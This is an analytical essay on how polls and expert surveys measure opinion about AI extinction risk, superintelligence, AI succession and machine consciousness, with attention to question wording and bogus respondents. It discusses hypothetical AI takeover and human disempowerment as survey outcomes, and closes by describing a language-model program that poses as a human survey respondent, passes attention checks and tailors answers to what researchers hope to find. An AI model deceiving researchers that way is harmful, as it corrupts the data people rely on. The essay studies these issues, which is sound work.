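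It is much harder to tell how the news in September 2026 affected opinion. Public First interviewed people for Politico days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, so its results probably reflect some of the alarm. The natural comparison is The Argument's poll from early summer, but that poll had different answer options and covered registered voters instead of all adults. Without polls that used the same question before and after the news, any estimate of its effect is a guess.

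Differences in question wording can look like a trend in support for pausing AI. In 2023, between 57% and 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In 2026, 48% told Politico that development should pause, and 31% that it should continue. The lower figure isn't good evidence that people became keener on AI while growing more afraid of it, because a six-month pause on some kinds of AI is a much smaller request than an open-ended pause. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll of 2,051 adults taken the same week as Politico's, found that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. They wanted to slow its development, but very few wanted to stop it completely. Most also thought America had to develop AI faster than China.

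Polls can get different results even with identical wording. YouGov's first poll found 69% in favour of the six-month pause. Within weeks, the company asked about a third of its second sample the same question and found 61% in favour. That eight-point drop is larger than the differences between the three wordings tested in the second poll (57%, 60% and 61%). The preceding questions probably affected the answers, and the weeks that had passed since the open letter calling for the pause may have too.

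### Should anyone build superintelligence?

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, has a stake in the answer because it is the non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development. Respondents read that "superhuman AI" exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, that supporters expect enormous benefits, and that critics warn of extreme risks. The survey classes 64% of respondents as "not bought in" and 16% as "bought in".

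"Not bought in" includes both the 30% who thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI and the roughly 34% who would develop it once someone had confirmed that it was safe and controllable. Some people in the second group may be eager for superhuman AI and only want it to work. Reporting that 64% of Americans oppose superintelligence would therefore make outright opposition seem more than twice as common as the poll found.

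Bryson Gillette also asked whether each of six risks was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. For the potential extinction of humanity, 66% said it was a good reason and 23% said it was a bad one. Some of the 23% may think extinction too unlikely to matter. Others may have misread the scale, which ran from "very good reason not to develop" to "very bad". A hurried respondent could easily have ticked "very bad" to mean that extinction would be very bad. The share on the "bad" side was almost the same for all six risks (22% to 24%). Misreading could explain that, but so could a group of respondents who like AI whatever the risk.

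The Public First poll has the opposite slant. Public First published the report under its own name, and the foreword is by Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, who complains that the media vilify AI and hopes that public support will grow. But Dupont and colleagues found that only 23% of Americans thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and 44% hadn't known that leading AI companies were trying. Few Americans favoured building it in either report, although the reports' backers would probably like different answers. The opposition weakened when Dupont and colleagues mentioned competition with China. Asked to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly even if China took the lead, 43% chose the frontier and 35% chose responsible development.

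### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which collected answers from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each respondent saw one of three questions about the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The table gives the median, the mean and the number of answers.

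| Version | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 5%, 15.7% (149) | 5%, 16.2% (1,321) |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10%, 20.5% (162) | 10%, 19.4% (661) |
| Future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 5%, 14.4% (655) |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it can't be more probable than all the ways combined. But researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about AI advances in general, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap as large as the one in 2023. Experts, too, seem to find an outcome more probable when the question supplies a cause.

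The question also combines two outcomes, human extinction and humans surviving without any power. A researcher who gives extinction a 1% chance and disempowerment a 9% chance would answer 10%, and so would one who gives extinction 9% and disempowerment 1%. Newspapers then leave out the second outcome. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a series of headlines reporting that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

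This is especially awkward for anyone interested in succession, because AI could take over civilisation through either outcome. It is also unclear whether a gentle takeover counts. A researcher who expects wise machines to run everything while people live at leisure might include that in her estimate as severe disempowerment, or might consider it benign and leave it out.

Critics in Scientific American had other objections to the survey's questions and sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions came from a "doomer" perspective, and some required respondents to assume that AI able to outperform humans at every task would be built. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, took part and regretted it because the survey didn't specify how AI would cause extinction.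 Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the survey left out AI ethics conferences and suspected that it attracted junior researchers with fewer emails to answer. The magazine reported that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, some of which had backed campaigns on AI's existential risks.

Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question of whether the long-run effects of human-level AI would be good or bad, but not to the three questions in the table, which don't ask respondents to assume that such AI will exist. On the long-run question, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction was only 9%. If the assumption had alarmed respondents, that figure would probably be higher than the figures in the table. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which probably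 made them more careful.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, told the magazine that it was worth knowing whether most AI researchers took existential risk seriously. Her fuller reply, AI Impacts' *FAQ*, addresses the suspicion that worried people were more likely to respond. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and about 95% of those who answered any questions finished the survey. The best evidence is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman AI also gave a median of 5%. This is a good answer to the charge that activists swamped the survey, but it doesn't show that the estimates are accurate, and Grace says people should treat them as rough. Grace and colleagues also mention an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers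 asked.

Who answers can affect the results even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put nearly the same question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject. Their mean estimate before the talk was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers.

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and that AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of them. On the version of the question about future AI advances, the median doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few of them change their minds. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version,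 gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% across all versions in the new survey. Researchers had become somewhat more worried at most, and any increase came well before the alarms of 2026.

The researchers disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When asked which pace would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster progress and 34% chose slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, but the surveys' different answer options may explain this as much as different opinions do. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open-ended question, according to Portfolio. Researchers, like The Argument's voters, can take extinction seriously without ranking it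 as their top concern.

Pollsters can avoid some of this vagueness by naming an event that anyone could check. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, a threshold far below human extinction. The median expert gave it a 62% chance.

None of these pollsters asked whether it would be acceptable for AI to replace humanity. Bryson Gillette came closest. In its poll, 65% of respondents called the replacement of human decision-making a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, but they weren't judging a world in which the machines were conscious and happy and humans had stepped aside willingly. A guest at Daniel Faggella's symposium who hoped for that world could have told Politico that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity and told Quinnipiac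 that he wasn't concerned.

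## Surveys and informal polls on AI successors and AI minds

No representative survey seems to have asked the public whether it would be acceptable or good for AI to replace humanity. The closest attempts are mostly polls that writers run among their own readers, and much of the argument is about which outcomes should be called "extinction" or "doom". There are better surveys on whether AI could have experiences and how people would want it treated, but someone can think an AI deserves kindness without wanting it to replace humanity.

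The blog post *my hobby running deranged surveys* reports the answers to unusual questions put to Americans in polls commissioned from a commercial pollster, with a few hundred respondents for each question. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad idea. Some of the 6% may want a cleverer servant rather than a successor, so the share who want superintelligence because it would replace humans is presumably lower. The 6% ceiling is rough, because it represents only 18 people in a sample of 300 and, as the post acknowledges, respondents may be trolling. When the question was about AI that recursively improves itself, the share in favour doubled to 12%. Dupont and colleagues had earlier found 23% in favour of trying to create a superintelligence.

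Many of those who objected to superintelligence probably thought of it as science fiction. In mid-2025, 25% of the blogger's respondents thought superhuman AI would ever be possible, and about half a year later 35% did. If the samples were alike, at least 40% of Americans called superintelligence a bad idea but did not say that anything like it was possible.

People were more favourable to improving humans. Two-thirds (66%) said they would choose to live forever in perfect health and youth, and 42% favoured cognitive enhancement for everyone, while 19% opposed it. Someone can want a better memory and no arthritis and still want to remain human, so these answers don't show support for humanity changing into its own successor.

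The pollster may also be part of the reason nobody has asked the harder question, about everyone choosing to die out. It reviews questions before running them, and it objected to a clause assuring people who opted to live forever that they could still choose to die at any time. It would probably object to this one too.

### Polling one's own followers

Polls on X about AI succession are free to run, but the people who answer may not represent the wider public. *Linkpost what are reasonable AI fears by Robin Hanson 2023* excerpts an essay by the economist Robin Hanson, who suspects that we readily treat AIs as outsiders partly out of prejudice against the idea of "a metal mind". One reader wondered how the people who see and vote in a Hanson poll on Twitter, as X was then called, compare with other populations.

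A poll of a successionist's social media followers could give a very different result from a survey of the public. Suppose 2% of the public would welcome AI successors, but 20% of the successionist's 100,000 followers would. If 2% of those sympathisers vote, compared with 1% of the other followers, the poll gets 400 votes for succession and 800 against. A third of the voters then favour succession, compared with 2% of the public. With a million followers, the result would seem more reliable but would be just as far off. Weighting by age or education wouldn't help much, because these voters differ from the public in their interest in the subject.

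Still, 400 votes would show that some people hold the view, and the replies might explain why, but we can't tell from either how common it is.

Some people arguing online claim that 5% to 10% of people in AI development would accept being supplanted by AI. This figure calls for the same caution, because it comes with no survey question, sample or count. Faggella remarked on how unusual the audience at his New York symposium was. That is also only an impression, but it suggests that even he thinks his view is rare.

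### When "we" includes machines

The Effective Altruism Forum held a week of debate on whether it is better, at the margin, to reduce the chance of "our" extinction or to improve the futures in which "we" survive. Readers voted on a scale from disagreement to agreement, and *Discussion Thread* collects their comments.

A footnote defined "our" and "we" as "earth-originating intelligent life". The organisers chose this definition because they thought most of the expected value probably lies in futures where digital minds (computer systems that have, or are supposed to have, experiences of their own) have moral standing and live well. But the footnote required only intelligence, so "we" would count as surviving even if an AI killed every human and carried on.

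One voter complained that the footnote completely changed the meaning of the statement, and decided to ignore it. An organiser conceded the problem and suggested counting a world with morally valuable digital minds as survival, and a world taken over by AI with no consciousness or moral value as extinction. The table compares the two definitions with the ordinary one, which concerns only the human species.

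| What happens | Human species | Debate's footnote | Organiser's suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone and no intelligent life remains | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
| AI without experiences kills everyone and carries on | Extinction | Survival | Extinction |
| Conscious, flourishing AI kills everyone and carries on | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
| People stop having children and leave the world to conscious, flourishing AI | Extinction | Survival | Survival |
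| AI takes charge and humans live on | Survival | Survival | Survival |

The suggested change deals with the case where an unconscious AI takes over, but it still treats a massacre and a peaceful handover alike, so long as the successors matter morally. Voters would also have to decide what has moral value before they could tell what they were voting on. One participant, Owen, objected that people might disagree about that indefinitely. He also asked whether the outcome would count as survival rather than extinction if one small component of an otherwise valueless AI had a little moral value.

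Owen took the footnote literally. He thought that most of the risk from AI was to the value of futures in which "we" survive, even if all humans die, so he voted against giving priority to extinction. Another reader thought he must have misread the scale. Someone equally afraid of AI who ignored the footnote could vote the opposite way, because she would see an AI that kills everyone as the clearest case of extinction. Averaging their votes would give a middling position that neither of them holds.

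The comments are more informative than the votes. One participant wouldn't consider it a great moral catastrophe if humanity died out through falling birth rates, and didn't object in principle to digital minds dying out either. A negative utilitarian, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters, saw nothing bad in extinction itself. Another participant feared that the future could be very bad if we treat digital minds the way we treat livestock. Unlike the existential-risk group in Schubert and colleagues' experiment, some people in the wider movement evidently don't mind extinction much, for reasons unrelated to whether humanity has a worthy successor.

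### Which AI outcomes count as doom

In a much smaller poll on the same forum, readers were asked to pick the mildest outcome of advanced AI that they would still call "doom". The options ranged from a catastrophe of suffering to a world in which everyone gets much better off but inequality grows. In between were human extinction, an AI keeping about a thousand people alive in a space station forever, and a bloodless AI takeover in which human welfare rises rapidly.

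Twenty-one people answered, and about 80% (roughly 17) did not count disempowerment as doom. This is one of the few polls to touch directly on succession, in this case without extinction. It does not show that 80% of effective altruists accept AI rule, because a person can think an outcome is bad, even very bad, without calling it doom. The options without bloodshed were also favorable to humans, who got richer or healthier as they lost control.

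The organiser disagreed with most of the respondents. He counted a bloodless takeover as doom if the AI kept humans from settling space, however well people on Earth lived, because so much of the future's value would be lost. He also saw some value in the AI settling the universe in our place. A commenter replied that nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's life just because they think it would be good to fill the universe with machines they made.

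People's estimates of the chance of doom depend on which outcomes they count as doom. Twelve people gave a probability that AI would cause mass loss of life, and the median was 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, but from only five to seven answers. A respondent who gave 15% for each would put the chance of doom at 15% if she left disempowerment out and 30% if she included it, even though she expected the same things to happen. Grace and colleagues had asked AI researchers about both outcomes in one question, so someone with the view of the 17 forum readers would have had to add the probabilities of two outcomes that she regards as morally quite different.

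### A survey of philosophers

Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced a survey by the philosopher Émile P. Torres and colleagues, open to professors and students. It had about 50 questions and took about 15 minutes. Torres wanted to know whether respondents thought extinction would be good, bad or neutral, whether causing or allowing it would be wrong, and how much the circumstances matter, such as whether the extinction is wholly voluntary or whether a new species of humans replaces ours.

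Replacement by a new human species differs from replacement by AI. Torres told readers that most of the survey was about "terminal extinction", in which the population falls to zero, stays there forever and leaves no successors. Other questions were about *Homo sapiens* turning into a posthuman species. A philosopher could accept descendants who differ from us as much as we differ from *Homo erectus* and still be appalled at the idea of AI replacing us. The announcement invited readers to take part and reported no results, so it provides only the questions and readers' complaints about them.

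The sharpest complaint was about the statement "A world without humanity would, all things considered, be good." Literally, it means that such a world would be good in itself, but most people would probably take it to mean that the world would be better without us than with us. Someone who loves both whales and people might think that an Earth full of whales but without people would be good, and that the present Earth, with people, is better. She would agree with the statement on the literal reading but disagree with it on the comparative one.

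Another statement was that extinction would probably result from a series of bad decisions and incompetent actions. A reader pointed out that someone who wants humanity to end might expect a series of decisions to bring it about, but regard them as the wisest we ever made. A utilitarian complained that many questions required predictions nobody is qualified to make, and said he had answered "neither agree nor disagree" to many, perhaps most, of them. If the results ever show a large middle group, some of its members will hold a definite moral theory but not know what it implies.

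Religious readers objected to the premise. One argued that on the Christian view humans live forever, so humanity never ends. Torres admitted to tacitly assuming that the world's religions are wrong about this. Researchers surveying the general public couldn't easily make that assumption.

### Do people think AI could have experiences?

Faggella's argument for a successor depends on the successor being conscious, so it matters whether other people think a machine could be. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues put the same questions to a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults and to 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences. Their paper, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), defines subjective experience as having one's own point of view, from which one perceives things and feels, for instance, pleasure or pain.

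| Question | US public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI has subjective experience now (median) | 5% | 1% |
| Chance that it will by 2034 (median) | 30% | 25% |
| Chance that it will by 2100 (median) | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that it never will (median) | 25% | 10% |
| Confidence needed before giving an AI some moral consideration (median) | 67% | 65% |
| Developers should never choose to build such AI | 41% agree, 31% disagree | 17% agree, 59% disagree |
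| Governments should ban it | 31% agree, 41% disagree | 66% disagree |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without experience | 59% agree, 14% disagree | 46% agree, 25% disagree |

The forecasts are less reliable than they look. Some respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and others had to give a probability for a given year. The public's median year for a 90% chance of AI with subjective experience was 2075, but the people who were given the year 2100 put the chance at only 60%. The version that asked for a year did not let people answer "never", which Dreksler and colleagues say may have made the forecasts too early. But when they fitted a curve to each person's answers and compared the two versions, they found no significant difference.

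Other surveys seem to contradict these figures. The AI, Morality, and Sentience survey (AIMS) surveyed 3,500 American adults, in nationally representative samples, in 2021 and 2023, and one in five said that some AI is already sentient. In the PRISM podcast interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the psychologist Lucius Caviola, who worked on several of the studies above, says that only about 23% of ordinary people think AI consciousness is possible even in principle. His interviewer, Will Millership, mentions a study in which 67% of Americans attributed some form of consciousness to large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

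The one-in-five figure is consistent with Dreksler and colleagues' median of 5%. If a fifth of people put the chance that AI has experiences today at 60% and everyone else puts it at 5%, the median is 5% and the average is 16%, which is the average they found. Caviola suggests that the 67% may reflect how answers were counted. On a scale from no consciousness at all to a great deal of it, anyone who isn't certain that AI lacks consciousness will choose a point just above zero, and a researcher who treats every answer above zero as belief in AI consciousness will include them all.

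The finding that 23% think AI consciousness is possible is harder to reconcile with a median forecast of a 60% chance by 2100. People who have never considered a question may say "no" when asked whether something is possible, then give a number near the middle when asked for its probability, so neither answer necessarily reflects a settled belief.

Specialists are much more confident than the 23% suggests. Caviola and the philosopher Brad Saad surveyed 67 experts on digital minds, philosophy of mind, AI and forecasting about machines with at least a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median expert gave a 90% chance that such minds are possible in principle and a 50% chance that the first would exist by 2050. The median forecast was that, within ten years of the first digital mind, digital minds would have as much capacity for welfare as all 8 billion humans together. On the view that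 total happiness is what counts, the machines' lives would then matter as much as ours. The experts were divided on whether those lives would be good or bad overall, and leaned only very slightly towards good. Caviola acknowledges that people who already take digital minds seriously may be more likely to study them, but he points out that AI researchers recruited from their conference papers gave similar forecasts.

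### A colleague called Emma

Caviola and Ali Ladak tested whether ordinary people would believe that a particular machine was conscious. They asked a representative sample of more than 1,000 Americans to imagine having an hour-long video call in 2100 with a new colleague, Emma, who is warm, a little shy at first, and then talks about her life and her dreams. In the scenario, they learn after the call that she is an AI. Respondents were then asked to rate, from 0 to 100, how far Emma has real feelings.

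In Caviola's telling, participants put a human close to 100, a chimpanzee a little lower, an ant at perhaps 45 and ChatGPT at about 10. Emma came just above ChatGPT. The researchers then gave other groups more and more reasons to believe in her:

- When all the experts agreed that she was conscious, her rating rose, but she stayed well below the ant.
- After a year of daily contact and a strong emotional bond, she gained a little more.
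- When she was also an exact digital copy of a human brain, she was very slightly below the ant.
- With a lifelike robot body as well, she drew level with it.
- In the last version, Emma was a childhood friend whose brain surgeons had replaced with chips, neuron by neuron, while she confirmed at each step that she felt the same. She finally passed the ant but remained closer to it than to the chimpanzee.

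Successionists usually stipulate that the heirs are conscious, but many people here wouldn't accept that even when every expert in the story vouched for it. To them, being replaced by a "conscious successor" may seem roughly like being replaced by ants. The last version of the story is also close to the merger that Altman and others have proposed, in which people gradually become machines. If a friend who has gone through it seems to feel barely more than an insect does, then a world where everybody has gone through it may seem like human extinction, even if the people still look familiar.

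The averages hide a lot of disagreement. Many participants gave Emma quite high ratings, while many others stayed close to zero in every version. Caviola stresses this division and worries that it will lead to conflict. Calum Chace, the other interviewer, recalls a book by Hugo de Garis that predicts war between "Cosmists", who think the future probably belongs to machines, and "Terrans", who would ban the machines. Chace finds the war far-fetched but thinks the potential for conflict is real.

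Caviola also accepts that people are bad at predicting how they'll feel about a technology that doesn't exist yet. Someone who has worked beside Emma for a year may find it much harder to compare her to an ant.

### From concern to replacement

A successionist could still find encouragement in the AIMS survey, in which 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI. People who already think such machines would deserve rights might come to think that they should succeed humanity.

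But 69% backed banning sentient AI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 7% must have supported both the rights and the ban, because 38 and 69 add up to 107. Those views are consistent, since someone can think that sentient AI should have rights if it exists and also that it should not exist. Similarly, a couple may decide not to have a child because they believe it would have a claim to be loved, fed and educated. Successionism requires the view that sentient AI should exist, which most of the public rejected.

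Only 31% did not back the ban, so at most 31% could have supported the rights but not the ban. Some of that 31% will have been undecided, and those who did want sentient AI to exist may have wanted it as a companion or a colleague without thinking that humans should be replaced by it.

Dreksler and colleagues point out that their survey, unlike AIMS, found no majority for a ban. Only 31% of their public sample agreed that governments should ban AI with subjective experience. Their five-point scale and "I don't know" option let people easily avoid taking sides, and 28% did. Even if all of those people had supported the ban, the total would have reached only 59%, so the answer options can't explain the whole gap. The surveys also took place in different years, and AIMS asked about "sentient" AI rather than AI with "subjective experience".

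41% agreed and 31% disagreed that developers should never choose to build conscious AI. The figures for a government ban were exactly reversed, with 31% in favor and 41% against. The reversal may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the figures are right, a fair number of Americans think companies shouldn't build conscious AI but don't want the government to stop them. In either case, neither proposal had majority support.

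People may want a ban because they fear that the machines would suffer, or because they want to protect humans. A convincing promise that the machines would be happy might win over the first group but wouldn't reassure the second, which is probably large. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 59% of the public thought AI with experiences would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without them. Chace, who gives talks on AI, tells PRISM that when he asks lay audiences whether the first superintelligence should be conscious, almost everyone says no, "because that's the Terminator". His account is anecdotal but consistent with the survey. Consciousness, which Faggella thinks makes a successor worthy, makes AI more frightening to many other people.

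Treating a machine decently also shows little about what people think it is owed. Caviola, Carter Allen and Joshua Lewis had a representative sample of Americans play a game with a version of ChatGPT that claimed to be conscious. In each of three rounds, participants could earn an extra five cents by pressing a button marked "harm", after which the AI begged them to stop. Most rated its capacity to suffer at or near zero, yet on average they pressed the button in only 1.4 of the three rounds and so gave up about eight cents. Many explained that they didn't think it could really suffer but didn't want to be the type of person who does such things. That is a reason to be gentle with a chatbot, but it has no bearing on who should run the world. Five cents is also a small incentive, and Millership wonders what would happen at a dollar.

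Dreksler and colleagues found far more support for protecting the welfare of animals than for protecting that of AI with experiences. Support for protecting such AI was closer to support for protecting businesses. If concern for a creature's welfare led people to accept it as their replacement, they would accept being replaced by animals more readily than by AI, but there is no sign of a movement in favour of replacement by animals.

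Dreksler and colleagues also asked respondents what an AI should be allowed and obliged to do if they were confident that it had experiences. Strong majorities said that it should be accountable for its actions, treat others well and behave honestly. More people agreed than disagreed that it deserved respect, legal protection and the kind of care we give pets. Support was lowest for autonomy, civil and political rights (such as voting) and computing rights (including access to energy and self-development). Even so, 49% of the public supported computing rights, compared with 35% of the AI researchers.

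## How the wording of a succession question changes the answer

Suppose a pollster asks, "Would it be acceptable for humanity to end painlessly if flourishing AI took its place?" A respondent may say no because she thinks humans must never die out, or because she is picturing a gas attack, a company acting without her consent, or machines that only appear happy. The pollster would count all of these answers as opposition to succession. Researchers have tested some parts of the question separately, but nearly always in surveys about other topics, so the effect of their wording on answers about succession is mostly conjecture.

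### What the question combines

The most direct evidence is about the absence of pain. Coleman and colleagues found that people judge painless extinction less harshly than painful extinction, but still judge it bad on average. Their respondents weren't told of any successor, and nobody seems to have tested whether pain matters as much when a successor exists.

The word "painlessly" in a succession question could describe either a gas that kills everyone in their sleep or a century without births. Respondents who imagine the gas will probably object more, but no study seems to have isolated this effect. Schubert and colleagues included a condition in which people were sterilised rather than killed, but they asked which of two losses was greater, not whether either was acceptable.

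The pollster also doesn't specify who decides. Many people who would accept a unanimous decision to have no more children would presumably object if a company made everyone infertile, though this is also a guess. Torres and colleagues' survey of philosophers covers voluntary extinction, but its announcement didn't include results.

"Flourishing" could mean that the machines are happy, or only that there are a lot of them and they run an impressive economy, and the difference probably matters. Dreksler and colleagues asked the American public how far various capacities contribute to a being's deserving moral consideration. For emotions, 44% answered "a great deal", compared with 39% for the capacity to have pleasant or unpleasant experiences and 25% for intelligence. A pollster might therefore get more support for heirs described as having emotions than for heirs described only as intelligent.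 That description could also reduce support, since most of the same public thought AI with experiences would be more dangerous. The heirs' values might matter too. People might find machines that loved Bach and protected whales more acceptable than equally happy machines with no interest in either, but no survey seems to have described such machines.

Some respondents won't believe that the machines are happy, however the pollster describes them. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad's survey of experts, the median forecast was that ten years after the first digital mind is created, 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist. So these experts expect many people to deny the experiences of machines that already have them, and it must be easier still to deny those of hypothetical machines in a questionnaire.

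The question also treats the good outcome as certain. Psychologists who study trolley problems, in which killing one person saves five, have found that people don't necessarily believe an outcome will happen just because the question says it will. In *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, Shou and Song report an experiment in which participants' estimates of how likely the stipulated outcomes were averaged well below 100%. In *Impact of uncertainty and ambiguous outcome phrasing on moral decision-making*, Shou, Olney and colleagues (2020) analysed 84 people's answers to 18 dilemmas and found that their moral choices were associated with how likely they thought each outcome was.

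In a further study by Shou and colleagues, participants were less willing to kill the one person when the text said what "will" happen than when it gave the chance as "100%". People often use "will" for what they expect, as when they say that a battery will last an hour and a half. A pollster who writes that the heirs "will be happy" may therefore get less support than one who writes that they have a 100% chance of being happy. *Intuitive Probabilities and the Limitation of Moral Imagination*, by Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, reports seven studies with 968 people, in which intuition overrode the stipulated outcomes even when the researchers stated them explicitly.

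Finally, the question doesn't mention the possibility of humans and AI living side by side. Of two people who would both much prefer that, one might say no because of that preference, while the other might say yes because they find replacement tolerable. Offering coexistence as an option would probably reduce the apparent support for replacement, perhaps by a lot, but no study seems to have compared the two wordings.

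Polls that ask whether the same outcome is "acceptable", is "permissible" or "should" happen might get different results. Shou and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that "permissible" makes people think of law and convention, while asking whether someone "should" do something can lead to harsher moral judgments.

### When respondents change the scenario

*'Scenario Adjustment' in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, Deshazo and Johnson, 2007) describes two problems with surveys about what people would pay for things they can't yet buy. The first is scenario rejection, in which respondents choose to keep things as they are because they don't think the proposed alternative would work. The second, scenario adjustment, is less obvious: a respondent considers the alternative but assumes that, in her own case, it would differ from the description. People asked about AI heirs may likewise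 answer a different question from the one the pollster asked. One person may say no because she believes machines can't feel anything, while another may accept that they have feelings but assume they would be ruthless.

The blogger whose paid polls covered superintelligence also asked Americans about a world of plenty. Only 51% favoured it, which surprised the blogger enough to try two reworded versions. The last column in the table is 100% minus the other two.

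| What everyone would have | In favour | Opposed | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom to work on whatever they like, a high quality of life, and robots to do the rest | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| Plenty conjured up by magic and taken from nobody | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Ten times their present income, after inflation | 39% | 19% | 42% |

The magic version was supposed to reassure people who feared that robots would take their jobs, but support fell by 13 percentage points. The income version had almost the same support as the magic version. Far more people took neither side, so opposition was much lower, a difference that the percentages in favour do not show.

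Some respondents may have thought such a generous offer must have a catch, which is a form of scenario rejection. But one reader of the results argued that too much leisure would ruin people. Someone who thinks that accepts the scenario and expects it to turn out badly. People can say no to succession for either kind of reason. The objection "your machines wouldn't really be happy" contradicts the pollster's description, while "a world without people would be a sad place" doesn't. A pollster who records only yes or no can't tell these objections apart.

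Removing people's stated objections doesn't always change their answers. In the poll on living forever in perfect health, the main worries included overpopulation and inequality. The blogger ran another version in which both problems were solved and got almost the same result. The blogger guesses that people object to the general feel of the idea more than to any specific problem. That may be right, but respondents may also have doubted that the problems would be solved. Overpopulation may also have seemed irrelevant, because the question was whether respondents would choose to live forever themselves.

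The poll was also too small to reliably detect a small effect of wording. Only 34% had answered no or "not sure" to the original wording. If the new wording had changed a tenth of those answers to yes, support would have risen by 3.4 points. With 300 people answering each version, chance alone could easily produce a difference of 7 points.

In the blogger's polls on AI, AI that recursively improves itself had twice the support of superintelligent AI (12% against 6%), although many researchers expect the first to lead to the second. The blogger suspects that people were reacting to how the words sounded, and "improving" does sound more pleasant than "superintelligent". But some respondents may have expected the improvement to level off before it became dangerous, which would make their answers consistent. Other changes of wording make little difference. When the blogger asked about a safe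 way to change one's appearance, mentioning the chance to look like a celebrity moved the results by no more than one point.

All these polls have serious limits. The pollster's terms forbid publishing results under its name, so outsiders cannot check how it recruits people, and the respondents had signed up to answer questions for gift cards. The pollster's screening also affected the wording, so people asked about living forever read only that they could change their minds if they got bored. The blogger apparently ran the abundance questions one after another, without randomly assigning people to a version, so differences between the samples may account for part of the 13-point drop.

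### Why a small "yes" is hard to trust

If a poll found that 6% of people wanted AI to replace humanity, successionists could not safely claim millions of supporters, because bogus answers could account for the result. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) reports an opt-in survey of 11,114 Americans by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan research organisation. In it, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, 8% to have served on a rare type of icebreaker and 6% to use Fizzypress, a social media platform Pew had invented. Altogether, 18% gave an impossible or nearly impossible answer to at least one of four trap questions.

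These people mostly want to finish quickly and collect the reward, and they tend to say yes. Mercer found that 7% answered yes to at least 10 of 15 unrelated questions, compared with 1% to 2% in earlier random samples that answered a similar set. A few careless respondents can therefore outnumber the people who sincerely hold a rare opinion. Suppose that 2% of sincere respondents accept replacement by AI, that a tenth of the sample is careless, and that 60% of the careless respondents say yes. The poll will show 7.8% acceptance, nearly four times the rate among sincere respondents, and about three-quarters of the yes answers will come from careless ones.

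Opt-in polls can still give good estimates of common opinions, according to Pew Research Center's *Q&A*. If half the public opposes something, a few careless answers make little difference, but they matter more when an opinion or behavior is rare. Pew says such polls have exaggerated, for example, support for political violence and how many people drank bleach to protect against COVID-19.

Fraudulent responses can also make surveys show trends that never happened. In 2025 the Bible Society reported that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12%, and that it had also risen among young people. It withdrew the report in March 2026 after YouGov found fraudulent responses in its data (Research Live, *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*). In another British survey, cited by Pew Research Center, the share of churchgoing Christians among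 people aged 18 to 34 fell from 8% to 6%. Careless respondents often claim to be young, so a finding that young people are unusually keen on AI successors would also be suspect.

Respondents who answer as a joke are harder to detect, because someone who jokingly says they would welcome rule by robots may answer every other question truthfully, including the one about the Space Station.

The newest worry is that AI might answer survey questions about AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that used a language model to fill in surveys while pretending to be a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. It could also answer questions about a short scenario, and could work out what a researcher hoped to find and give matching answers.

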